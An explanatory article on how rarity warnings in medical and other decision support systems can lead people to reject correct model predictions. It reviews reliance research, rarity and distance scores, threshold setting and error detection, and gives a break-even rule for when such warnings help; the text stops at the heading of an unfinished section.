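# Warning people against over-relying on a model when the model is right and they are wrong

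## How a warning can stop someone from accepting a correct prediction

A decision support system is software that gives a prediction or recommendation to a person who then makes the final decision. Doctors use such systems to suggest diagnoses, and banks use them to estimate whether a borrower will repay. The system's model is trained on past cases and tends to make more mistakes on cases unlike them. A designer can therefore add a rarity warning, a message that the training data contained few similar cases. The warning is meant to keep people from following the model blindly where it is least reliable, but it can also lead a person who is wrong to reject a correct prediction.

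In a hypothetical case, a patient with dark skin sees a clinician about a ring-shaped rash on the thigh. The clinician first diagnoses ringworm, a fungal infection, but the true cause is early Lyme disease, a bacterial infection spread by ticks. Blood tests are often negative at this stage, so the diagnosis depends mostly on how the rash looks. The clinician uploads a photograph to a decision support system, which predicts Lyme disease. Few photographs in the training data showed dark skin, so the screen also displays a warning: "This system learned from few patients like this one. Treat its suggestion with caution." The clinician was about to change the diagnosis but, after reading the warning, stays with ringworm and prescribes an antifungal cream. The patient goes home without the antibiotics that would have treated Lyme disease.

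Nothing malfunctioned here. The model was right, and the warning was true.

### Why few examples make a model less dependable

A model learns by adjusting its internal settings until its predictions fit the training examples. If it has only a few dozen photographs of a rash on dark skin, the pattern it learns may depend heavily on chance features of those photographs. Training also rewards a low average error, and errors on a small group barely affect that average. If 2% of the photographs show dark skin and the model gets 30% of them wrong, those mistakes add only 0.6 percentage points to the overall error rate.

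In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) give the example of a disease screening tool trained on data collected during a dengue fever outbreak. Because dengue cases fill the training data, the tool may later diagnose dengue too often and miss influenza and the common cold. An illness can therefore be rare in the training data even if it is common in the clinic. Often, though, illnesses that are rare in the clinic are also rare in the data. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on dermatology questions, and the models started with lower accuracy in less prevalent categories such as genetic and metabolic disease.

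A model whose average accuracy drops from 92% on common cases to 78% on rare inputs is still right on about 78 of every 100 rare inputs, but the warning appears on all 100.

A model's weakness on a case doesn't imply that a person will do better. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a model that gave good treatment advice overall but worse advice in complex cases. Physicians working without the model chose the best treatment in only 47.1% of the complex cases. Complexity differs from rarity, but complex and rare cases can both be hard for the model and the person alike. Sometimes the person needs help most with the unusual case. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, physicians made 1,680 diagnoses before and after consulting a language model. They went from wrong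 to right 435 times and never from right to wrong. Those diseases are rare among patients but may not have been rare in the model's training data, so the result does not directly test rare inputs, though it does make the Lyme case look less contrived.

### What can happen when the person and the model disagree

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way of sorting these situations that many later studies use. The person records a first answer, sees the model's prediction, then gives a final answer. If the first answer and the prediction differ and one of them is right, four outcomes are possible. A fifth category covers cases where both are wrong.

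The counts in the table come from Chanda and colleagues, who had 46 physicians make 736 decisions, first alone and then with access to a language model's answer and its citations. The study did not include a rarity warning.

| Outcome | First answer | Model's prediction | What the person does | Decisions in Chanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good switch | Wrong | Right | Changes to the model's answer | 110 |
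| Wrongly staying | Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | 61 |
| Correctly staying | Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | 31 |
| Bad switch | Right | Wrong | Changes to the model's answer | 17 |
| Both wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Keeps, switches or finds a third answer | 44 |

The 44 follows by subtraction, and it includes any decisions where physician and model gave the same wrong answer.

A rarity warning, if it works, makes people less willing to switch to the model's answer. This prevents some bad switches, as the designer intends, but it also prevents some good ones, as happened with the clinician. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study made 110 good switches and 17 bad ones, so a warning that discouraged switching in every case could have prevented many more good switches than bad ones. The proportions could be quite different among rare inputs alone, and whether a given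 warning helps overall depends on those proportions.

People often keep a wrong answer when the model is right, even without a warning. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. When a participant's first answer was wrong and the model's was correct, those who saw the prediction with no explanation switched only about 30% of the time. Some caution was sensible, because the researchers had picked the reviews so that the model erred on half of them.

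Medical studies with more accurate models show the same pattern, with worse consequences. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 clinicians diagnosed ear images. The clinician's first diagnosis differed from the model's in 499 assessments. Clinicians were right in 95.9% of the 395 cases where they accepted the model's diagnosis and in 31.7% of the 104 where they rejected it. The second reading came three months after the first, so clinicians may have changed some diagnoses without the model's influence. In a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that examiners disregarded a correct suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. That is about twice the share in which a correct suggestion led them to change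 a wrong diagnosis to a right one. A rarity warning would add to this existing reluctance.

Researchers disagree about how to classify cases where the person and the model are both wrong. In the Lyme disease example, this would happen if the model had predicted eczema. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out because they see reaching the right answer from there as a matter of collaboration more than reliance. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which used multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test, counts a switch from one wrong answer to another as over-reliance, because the person would have learned more by working through the problem. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found three competing naming schemes for the same combinations of first answer, advice and final answer, so anyone comparing results across studies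 has to check which scheme each one uses. When both are wrong, a warning can help only if it leads the person to look for a third answer.

The table omits the remaining 473 decisions, in which the physician's first answer and the model's were both right. When the two agree, the final answer doesn't show whether the physician relied on the model. A warning could still do harm in these cases. In Chanda and colleagues' data, physicians abandoned a right answer 23 times. The model was wrong in 17 of those cases, but in the other six it had also given the right answer. A warning that casts doubt on the prediction could plausibly make such reversals more common.

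### Why the system cannot spare the correct predictions

Nobody can build a system that avoids this problem by showing the warning only when the model is wrong, because that would require already knowing which predictions are wrong.

Here *x* is the input (the photograph), *f(x)* is the model's prediction and *y* is the true diagnosis. The prediction is correct if *f(x)* equals *y*, but nobody in the consulting room knows *y* yet. The software decides whether to warn without using *y*, by comparing *x* with the training data using one of several methods that vary in quality.

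To warn people only when the model is wrong, a designer would need a rule that picks out, from *x* alone, exactly the cases where *f(x)* is wrong, and such a rule would make the warning pointless. With two possible diagnoses, the designer could reverse the prediction whenever the rule fired, and the combined system would never be wrong. With more than two, the rule would not supply the right diagnosis, but the system could withhold its prediction whenever the rule fired, so every prediction shown would be correct.

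Sometimes no rule based on a case's features can warn people only when the model is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two loan applications with identical features and identical predictions, where one borrower defaults and the other repays. Any message computed from the features must be the same for both applications, so a warning against the wrong prediction would also appear with the correct one.

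Without knowing the true answer, a system can estimate how likely a particular prediction is to be wrong. This is called error detection, and rarity is one clue it can use. With better estimates, more of the warnings go to wrong predictions, but some correct predictions will still get one.

The clinician also knows less than people who override automation successfully. Fok and Weld mention experienced photographers, who switch off a camera's automatic exposure in snowy landscapes because they recognise that it errs there. These photographers know which way the exposure will be wrong and how to correct it. The clinician learns only that the patient is unusual for the model, not whether the model finds Lyme disease too often or too rarely on dark skin. The warning therefore gives no more reason to doubt a prediction of Lyme disease than a prediction of ringworm.

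People can react to a cue even when it does not indicate whether the model is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 participants judged used-car prices with help from a model that combined photographs and written specifications. The researchers kept the model 75% accurate whether or not its photo-based and specification-based assessments agreed. Participants who saw that the two agreed followed the model more, regardless of whether it was right. Seeing disagreement did not change participants' decisions, so a cautionary display may have no effect. When participants did override the model, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. People who could not tell which predictions were wrong would do roughly the same, because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong.

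### Two senses of over-reliance

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is neglecting or under-using it. They attributed disuse largely to false alarms. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treated both as failures of "appropriate reliance", a term that later research on AI advice adopted. On Parasuraman and Riley's account, a rarity warning on a correct prediction works as a false alarm about the prediction, even though it is a true statement about the patient.

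"Over-reliance" has at least two meanings, which lead to opposite conclusions about the Lyme case. In the outcome sense, a person over-relies by following the model when it is wrong. In the process sense, a person over-relies by following it without adequate grounds, whether or not it is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses both. Its general definition includes accepting incorrect outputs, but it classifies reported incidents by looking for reliance "without adequate verification, supervision, or critical evaluation". *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a clinical trial, uses the process sense when it defines automation bias as "the uncritical acceptance of automated output".

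In the same case without the warning, the clinician sees "Lyme disease", accepts it without a second look at the rash, and prescribes antibiotics. Judged by its outcome, this was a good switch and not over-reliance, but the process was over-reliant because the clinician would have accepted a wrong prediction just as quickly.

Someone who cares about process might want the warning even here, because the same habit will fail some later patient and because the clinician's autonomy and responsibility for the decision also matter. The law partly supports this view. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) points out that Article 14 of the EU AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to take account of people's tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. Someone who cares about outcomes will call the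 warning a mistake because it left a patient with untreated Lyme disease.

Fok and Weld give two reasons against judging reliance by outcomes. Nobody can apply the test until the result is in, and following the model can pass in one case and fail in an identical one. They prefer to ask whether the model could be expected to do better than the person. This also differs from the process sense, because it concerns the odds rather than how carefully anyone thought. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gets 75% of such rashes right on dark skin and clinicians get 60%. Then following the model is the better policy even though the patient is a rare input, and a clinician who follows it automatically is doing the right thing for poor reasons. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following advice on a problem the person would solve better alone. The clinician isn't over-relying by that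 definition either, because alone they would have said ringworm.

The process view also has trouble with the original case. After reading the warning, the clinician went back to ringworm without examining the rash again or looking up how Lyme disease appears on dark skin. That first answer had received no more scrutiny than the model's. If accepting the model's prediction without checking it counts as over-reliance, it is hard to call this an improvement. Anyone who defends the warning on grounds of process has to show that it makes people re-examine the case, which is a stronger claim than that it makes them switch to the model's answer less often.

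## Measuring how rare an input was, and what rarity says about error

The software calculates a rarity score, which is higher when the training data has fewer cases similar to the new one, and shows a rarity warning if the score passes a threshold. The designer chooses how to calculate the score and where to set the threshold, so whether the clinician with the Lyme disease patient sees a warning depends on those choices.

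### Ways of scoring rarity

The simplest method checks each feature separately against its range in the training data. If the model learned from patients aged 18 to 90 and the new patient is six, the software gives a warning, and the reason is easy to understand. But a range check misses gaps inside the range. If everyone in the training set is in their twenties or eighties, a 50-year-old passes the check even though the set includes no one near that age. The check also misses unusual combinations. Suppose the software measures how pale the skin around a rash is and how sharply the rash stands out. The clinician's patient has darker skin than most people in the training photographs, and a rash that stands out more than most. Each value falls within its range, yet hardly any training photograph combines the two.

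Counting similar cases handles combinations better. The designer picks some attributes, such as skin tone and the shape of the rash, and the software counts the training cases that share them with the patient. Picking the attributes is difficult. Out of 10,000 photographs, 200 might show dark skin, 12 a ring-shaped rash on dark skin, and one a ring-shaped rash on a dark-skinned thigh. Using too many attributes makes every patient unique, while counting by skin tone alone would miss that only 12 of the 200 photographs show a ring-shaped rash. Someone must also have recorded skin tone for every photograph.

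Distance methods treat each case as a list of numbers and measure how far apart two lists are, so they don't need categories. For a table of patient data, the numbers are the features. The software usually standardises each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a feature measured in large units does not dominate the distance. For a photograph, the software usually takes the several hundred numbers that a neural network computes just before its final step. The ordinary (Euclidean) distance between cases *a* and *b* is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers.

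The rarity score is then the average distance from the new case to its *k* nearest training cases. If the clinician's patient lies at distances of 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.7 and 1.9 from the five nearest training photographs, the score with *k* = 5 is 1.4. With *k* = 1, a single stray photograph could make the patient look familiar, but with *k* = 100, a patient with twelve close matches would still look rare because the other 88 neighbours match poorly.

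The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case lies from the centre of the training data, allowing for the way features vary together:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

- x is the list of features of the new case, and μ is the list of their averages in the training data.
- x − μ is therefore the difference between the new case and the average one. The raised T turns this column of numbers into a row, so that the multiplication gives a single number.
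- Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features rises and falls together.
- Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of that table. Multiplying by it shrinks differences in directions where training cases vary a lot and enlarges them where training cases vary little.

With two standardised features whose correlation is ρ, the formula reduces to D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²), where *a* and *b* count standard deviations from the average. Suppose *a* measures the paleness of the skin, *b* measures the sharpness of the rash, and rashes in the training photographs stand out more on paler skin, with ρ = 0.8. The clinician's patient has *a* = −2 and *b* = 1, which gives D² = 8.2 / 0.36, or a distance of about 4.8. Another patient with equally dark skin and a faint rash, at *a* = −2 and *b* = −1, gets a distance of about 2.2. The ordinary distance from the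 average is about 2.2 for both patients. The Mahalanobis distance is larger for the first because it accounts for the correlation, and a sharp rash on dark skin breaks the usual pattern.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common distance-based measure of rarity for a model that sorts cases into classes, which computes the input's distance to the centre of each class and keeps the smallest. It works well if each class forms a single rounded cloud of cases. If a disease has two different appearances, the centre falls between them, where there may be no cases. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) found that the shape of these clouds varied a lot between image networks, and that a nearest-neighbour distance within the class was close to the best choice in every network.

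### Setting the threshold

Developers commonly set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on ordinary cases. They set aside, say, 1,000 ordinary photographs that the model never trained on, compute each one's average distance to its five nearest training photographs, and sort the results. If the 950th value is 1.2, the software warns about any patient whose photograph scores above 1.2, including the clinician's patient at 1.4.

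The photographs have to be held out because a training photograph is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, and would lower the threshold.

Because 1.2 is the 95th percentile, 50 of the 1,000 ordinary photographs also score above it. So 5% of ordinary patients will trigger the warning however good the model is. The developers could cut this to 1% by using the 99th percentile, but if that raises the threshold to 1.5, the clinician's patient will no longer get a warning. The percentile determines how often the warning appears on ordinary cases, but it doesn't measure how often the model is wrong on cases above the threshold.

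### Area of applicability: a threshold tied to error

Environmental scientists have a more developed practice, because they often map a whole continent from a few clusters of field samples. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed a five-step method for marking the part of a map where a model's tested accuracy can be expected to hold. They call this part the model's area of applicability.

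1. Standardise every feature, such as temperature or rainfall.
2. Multiply each feature by its importance to the model, so that being unusual in a feature the model barely uses counts for little.
3. Find the distance from the new location to the nearest training location, using the weighted features.
4. Divide this by the average distance between pairs of training locations. The result is the dissimilarity index. In their illustration the nearest training point lies 2.46 away and the average distance is 2.29, so the index is 2.46 / 2.29 = 1.07.
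5. Compute the same index for the training locations themselves and take the 95th percentile as the threshold. A new location above it falls outside the area of applicability.

The last step depends on cross-validation, in which developers split the training data into parts ("folds"), leave out one part at a time, and test the model on it. Meyer and Pebesma measure the distance from each training location to the nearest one in a *different* fold. How the data are split matters when they come in clusters. Ten samples from the same hillside are nearly identical, so if they are in different folds, the distances are tiny and almost everywhere else seems unfamiliar by comparison. Several photographs of one patient would cause the same problem in a medical system, and the solution is to keep them in the same fold.

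To choose the percentile, they built 972 simulated mapping tasks in which they knew the true value everywhere. They tried six percentiles and compared the error inside each resulting area with the error that cross-validation had predicted. They chose the 95th because the two errors agreed almost exactly on average. In one of these tasks, the typical error (root mean square error, on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it. The dissimilarity index also correlated with the size of the error from place to place, at 0.71 with the importance weights and 0.62 without them.

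The published version of the method uses a different cut-off, the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles), according to *waywiser* (2023), which describes software that implements the method. *A novel applicability domain technique for mapping predictive reliability* explains that chemists use the same formula with average distances to the *k* nearest compounds. If distances followed a bell curve, this rule would flag roughly one ordinary case in 300, compared with one in 20 for the 95th percentile. Distances often have a long upper tail, so the real share may be higher, and a designer should measure it.

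*The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) describes later software with two features that could be used in a rarity warning. The first counts the training points within the threshold distance of a new location, because the original index doesn't distinguish between one nearby point and many. The second fits a curve relating dissimilarity to the errors observed in cross-validation, so the software can report an expected error for each location instead of only saying that the location is unusual.

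In Meyer and Pebesma's simulations, the features determined the outcome almost completely, so most errors came from missing data. They expect a weaker link between dissimilarity and error where the features predict the outcome poorly. Rashes are probably such a case, because different diseases can look alike however many photographs a model has seen. Meyer and Pebesma add that a high dissimilarity doesn't necessarily mean a large error. The model may extrapolate correctly, and the index only marks places where nobody has checked its predictions.

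### How many warnings land on wrong predictions

Suppose a clinic with 10,000 patients uses the model from the earlier example, which is right on 92% of common cases and 78% of rare inputs. The rare inputs are the 200 patients who have dark skin. The warning appears for 80% of them and for 5% of the other patients. Assume too that, among the other patients, those who trigger the warning are no harder to diagnose than those who don't.

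| | Patients | Warnings | Warnings on wrong predictions | Wrong predictions without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients | 9,800 | 490 | 39 | 745 |
| Patients with dark skin | 200 | 160 | 35 | 9 |
| Total | 10,000 | 650 | 74 | 754 |

The model is wrong in about 11% of cases with a warning and 8% of cases without one, so the warning carries some information. But 576 of the 650 warnings accompany correct predictions, and 754 of the model's 828 mistakes come with no warning, so the absence of a warning gives a clinician little extra reason to trust a prediction. Whether flagging 74 errors justifies 576 warnings on correct predictions depends on what clinicians do when they see a warning, which the next section works out.

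### Rare inputs and out-of-distribution inputs

Researchers often discuss rarity as part of out-of-distribution detection, but an out-of-distribution input is one from a different source or population than the training data, and it does not have to look rare. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) use road signs to show the difference in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions that a car built for European roads was designed for. A European sign that appears in only a handful of training images is inside those conditions, but the model may not have learned it. Hodge et al. also describe failures in which the data were adequate but the training process still left a gap, which no rarity score can be expected to find.

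For a warning, the most important difference between changes of source is whether the model can still be right. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, changes, but the relation between input and correct answer, *p(y|x)*, stays the same. Li and colleagues give the example of moving from handwritten to typed characters, where an "A" is still an "A". In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class the model has never seen, so every answer it can give is wrong.

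| Case | Example for the skin model | Can the prediction be right? | Would a rarity score be high? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare input | Lyme disease on dark skin | Yes | Usually |
| Covariate shift | The same diseases photographed with a new camera | Yes | Depends on how much the images change |
| Semantic shift | A disease missing from the model's list | No | Not if it resembles a disease on the list |
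| Poorly learned but common | Two common rashes that the model confuses | Yes | No |

When a patient's disease is missing from the model's list, the model cannot predict it correctly, so a warning cannot persuade anyone to reject a correct prediction. Warnings are therefore safest under this kind of change, called semantic shift. But an experiment by Li and colleagues shows that distance can fail completely as a measure of rarity in such cases.

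### AUROC, and a detector that could not find dogs

That experiment uses the standard measure of how well a score separates two groups, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For every threshold, the curve plots the share of target cases that the threshold catches against the share of other cases that it flags by mistake. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen target case has a higher score than a randomly chosen case from the other group, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

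Suppose two wrong predictions have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones have scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The wrong prediction has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one correct prediction, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

A rarity score's AUROC depends on which two groups are being compared. For novelty detection, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (2021) compares ordinary test patients with patients from some other group. Error detection compares the model's wrong predictions with its right ones. A score can do well at the first task and badly at the second, so readers can't tell which task was measured if a product description quotes only "AUROC 0.9".

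Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks to about 95% accuracy. They then showed it dogs and tried to detect them as unfamiliar using the Mahalanobis distance, but the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Separating cats from airplanes and trucks didn't require features that also separate cats from dogs, so the network's internal representations of dogs overlapped with those of cats. A skin model could similarly represent an unfamiliar disease as a familiar one if the unfamiliar disease shares the features that distinguish the familiar ones.

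They argue that distance-based methods detect whether an input produces unusual features, while uncertainty-based methods detect whether the model is unsure which of its known classes applies. Neither detects whether the input came from a different distribution. A photograph containing both a desk and a lamp makes a model uncertain, though nothing about its source is unusual. A model can also be confident about an object of a kind it has never seen. Across 14 image models, uncertainty scores set to flag 5% of ordinary images missed more than 60% of the out-of-distribution ones on average.

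Another problem with distance is that most features are irrelevant to any particular kind of novelty. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions in the feature space, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the novel images, and directions that helped detect one kind of image made other kinds harder to detect.

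They also tested a popular remedy that trains the model to be uncertain on a collection of outliers. It improved detection on most of their benchmarks for unseen classes but cut accuracy by more than 10% on inputs with covariate shift. This would be a bad trade for a decision support system. The clinician's patient has a disease the model knows, and the model needs to still recognise it on dark skin.

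### Distance against confidence as a detector of errors

Since the designer cares about wrong predictions, the obvious alternative to a rarity score is the model's confidence, usually the probability it assigns to the answer it chose. The two are easy to compare, and in the most direct test available, confidence predicts errors clearly better on ordinary data.

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network on a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The network misclassified 708 of 10,000 test images. Wrong predictions were on average farther from the centre of their predicted class (0.714) than right ones (0.558). But distance detected errors less well than confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.822 compared with 0.923. Adding distance to a score built from confidence and a closely related measure lowered the AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881.

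If the system had warned about the 1,000 images with the lowest confidence, it would have caught 425 of the 708 errors and put warnings on 575 correct predictions. Warning about the 1,000 most distant images would have caught 247 errors and put warnings on 753 correct predictions. Choosing 1,000 images at random would have caught about 71 errors. Distance is therefore much better than chance at finding errors, but a warning based on distance is more likely to fall on a correct prediction than one based on confidence. Gogulapati used one dataset, one training run and a deliberately basic distance, and tested no unusual images, so the result gives little evidence about rare inputs.

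Shin and Kim compared stronger distance methods under 77 test conditions, including blurred and noisy photographs, natural images chosen because they fool classifiers, and drawings and other renditions of familiar objects. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting errors in three of their networks.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
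| Distance to nearest training images of any class | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Confidence combined with distance inside the predicted class | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

The Mahalanobis result for the first network is below 0.5, so its wrong predictions tended to look more typical than its right ones. A rarity warning based on that score would have appeared on correct predictions more often than a warning shown at random. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) similarly notes that methods tuned to find out-of-distribution inputs generally do worse at finding errors.

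This test may somewhat undervalue distance scores. Shin and Kim scored each condition separately, so a distance score got no credit for correctly rating a blurred photograph as less reliable than a sharp one, although a clinic sees both. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) similarly criticizes researchers for usually evaluating ordinary and out-of-distribution inputs separately, although a deployed system receives them mixed together.

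The bottom row of the table suggests a better way to use distance. Shin and Kim first removed the directions in which the features vary most, because confidence already reflects most of that information. They then measured how far an image lay from correctly classified training images *of the class the model had predicted*. For the clinician's patient, this would mean comparing the photograph with others of Lyme disease. It could be unusual among all the photographs yet typical of that group. Combined with confidence, this distance matched or improved on confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests across five networks. The average gains were small, and were largest where confidence alone detected errors poorly. The method still can't catch an image that looks typical of the wrong class.

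### Confidence at a new hospital

Benchmark images differ greatly from those seen in a clinic. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) report the largest recent medical test. They trained two models on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them on images from that hospital, from Stanford Hospital, and from two hospitals in Hanoi that they treated as one site. They counted each combination of an X-ray and a possible finding, such as fluid in the lungs, as one decision, for a total of 303,768 per model.

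The models still ranked X-rays from least to most suspicious fairly well at new hospitals. For one model, the AUROC for diagnosis fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, possibly because radiologists had labelled the Hanoi images more carefully. The thresholds carried over badly. With the same threshold, that model caught 42.4% of X-rays showing oedema (fluid in the lung tissue) at the original hospital and 0.8% at Stanford, although it still ranked them well there.

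Those were thresholds for reporting a disease, but a rarity threshold could fail for similar reasons. If a new hospital's equipment makes every image slightly unfamiliar, a warning meant for 5% of ordinary patients might appear for half of them. Developers could easily recompute the percentile on local images, since this requires no diagnoses. But doing so would bring the warning rate back to 5% even if the model had become less accurate on everyone, so they would need some local diagnoses to check its accuracy.

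Chapagai and colleagues then compared ways of detecting errors among the findings that the models reported. One was the decision margin, a form of confidence measured as the gap between the model's output and its threshold for reporting a finding. Another scored saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the model, by how concentrated the highlights were on the chest. The margin was the best single score in five of the six combinations of model and site, with AUROCs between 0.646 and 0.685. In the sixth, a check of whether the model's output stayed consistent when the image was mirrored did slightly better, 0.616 against 0.607. The margin beat the saliency score in all six. The study included no rarity score, so it doesn't show whether distance from the training data would have done better or worse.

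An AUROC of 0.65 is weak. When the researchers kept only the half of one model's Hanoi findings with the largest margins, the share of false findings fell from 57% to 42%, which still leaves a clinician with many confident mistakes. At the original hospital, saliency maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more common among errors, after accounting for the model's confidence. In Hanoi they were more common among correct findings, so the saliency score rule learned at the original hospital made error detection worse there. Developers who fit a curve from distance to expected error should check for a similar reversal before using it elsewhere.

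### When rarity still earns its place

Confidence comes from the same model whose judgement is in doubt, and it may not fall when the model has little relevant data. Meyer and Pebesma found this problem in random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Developers usually treat disagreement among the trees as a measure of uncertainty, but the trees may agree even far from the training data because they were all trained on the same samples. In the mapping task, the pattern of true errors matched the dissimilarity index but not the disagreement among the trees.

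Some medical evidence also favours using distance to spot unusual patients. *Trust Issues* (2020), a study of models that predict deaths in intensive care, concluded that uncertainty estimates don't reliably detect out-of-distribution patients. In a later benchmark on medical records, *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023), methods that measure distance to the training set generally detected them best. Some models, such as those that predict how long patients survive, have no ordinary class confidence to use. *CURE-OOD* (2026) tested scores designed for classifiers on these survival models, and after a change in how the images were acquired, some scores rated familiar patients as more foreign than unfamiliar ones. All three studies are about finding unusual patients, so they don't show how often the predictions for those patients were wrong.

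Some error signals use neither rarity nor the model's stated confidence. *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models* builds a second estimate of a patient's risk from summary statistics of the same training data and flags the patient when the two estimates disagree. This method does not flag a rare patient whose two estimates match.

On present evidence, a designer who wants warnings to appear on wrong predictions should start with confidence and add distance only if it improves error detection on the system's own cases. A designer can check this by collecting cases with known answers, computing each score, and counting how many errors and how many correct predictions lie above the threshold. There is more reason to use rarity where new kinds of case are likely, or where the model gives no usable confidence.

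It is hard to find enough cases of rare inputs. With the proportions used earlier, 1,000 patients with confirmed diagnoses would include 20 with dark skin and about four wrong predictions among them, far too few to compare two scores. The developers would need more than 11,000 patients to see 50 such errors, unless they deliberately collected photographs of dark skin. Meyer and Pebesma recommend using the dissimilarity index to decide where to gather data next. Training the model on some of the new photographs may help the next patient with dark skin more than any threshold would.

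## Working out when a warning does more good than harm

In the clinic example, 74 warnings appear on wrong predictions and 576 on correct ones. Whether the 74 justify the 576 depends on how often the person had a better answer than the model and how much the warning affects whether people switch answers.

### The break-even rule

Take only the cases where the warning appears and the person's first answer differs from the model's prediction.

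- *h* is the share where only the model is right, so switching helps.
- *o* is the share where only the person is right, so they should keep their own answer.
- In the remaining share, 1 − *h* − *o*, both are wrong.

Without the warning, people switch in a share *g₀* of the cases where only the model is right (good switching) and a share *b₀* of those where only they are right (bad switching). With the warning, these rates become *g₁* and *b₁*. People end up right by making a good switch or by correctly staying, so the share of correct final decisions is

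without the warning: h·g₀ + o·(1 − b₀)

with the warning: h·g₁ + o·(1 − b₁)

Subtracting the first from the second gives the change in correct decisions per case:

change = o·(b₀ − b₁) − h·(g₀ − g₁)

The first term is the bad switches the warning prevents, and the second is the good switches it prevents. If the warning reduces both kinds of switching, it does more good than harm when (b₀ − b₁) / (g₀ − g₁) is greater than h / o.

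Suppose a warning lowers good switching from 70% to 55% and bad switching from 60% to 40%. The table shows its effect on two sets of 1,000 cases.

| | h = 0.50, o = 0.30 | h = 0.40, o = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where only the person is right | 300 | 400 |
| Bad switches prevented | 60 | 80 |
| Cases where only the model is right | 500 | 400 |
| Good switches lost | 75 | 60 |
| Change in correct decisions | −15 | +20 |

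People respond to the warning in the same way in both columns. It reduces bad switching by 1.33 points for every point it reduces good switching, so it does more good than harm when h / o is 1 but not when h / o is 1.67.

A cruder warning might make people equally wary of right and wrong predictions, lowering both rates by the same number of points. It would help only if *o* is larger than *h*. When the person and the model agree, they are both right or both wrong, so *o* is larger than *h* exactly when the person alone is more accurate than the model on the warned cases. A fall in the model's accuracy from 92% to 78% doesn't justify a crude warning if clinicians working alone get 60% of the same cases right.

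If the model and the clinician make mistakes independently, those figures mean that only the model is right in 31.2% of cases (0.78 × 0.40) and only the clinician in 13.2% (0.60 × 0.22), a ratio of about 2.4. But a blurred photograph or an unusual rash may mislead both, and shared mistakes raise the ratio. If both were right in 55% of cases instead of the 46.8% expected by chance, only the model would be right in 23% and only the clinician in 5%, a ratio of 4.6. To do more good than harm, the warning would then have to prevent a much larger share of the switches to wrong answers than of the switches to right ones.

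The same arithmetic works when people see the prediction straight away and choose between two options, except that the shares of right and wrong predictions replace *h* and *o*. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the break-even ratio was 3. Participants who saw only the model's overall verdict followed 67.8% of its correct predictions and overrode 43.8% of its wrong ones. Those who also saw separate assessments and explanations followed 77.4% and overrode 35.4%, which made them more accurate overall (66.9% compared with 61.8%). A warning that moved people from the second pattern to the first would lose about 7.2 correct decisions in every 100 and gain 2.1.

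### A worked case from throat medicine

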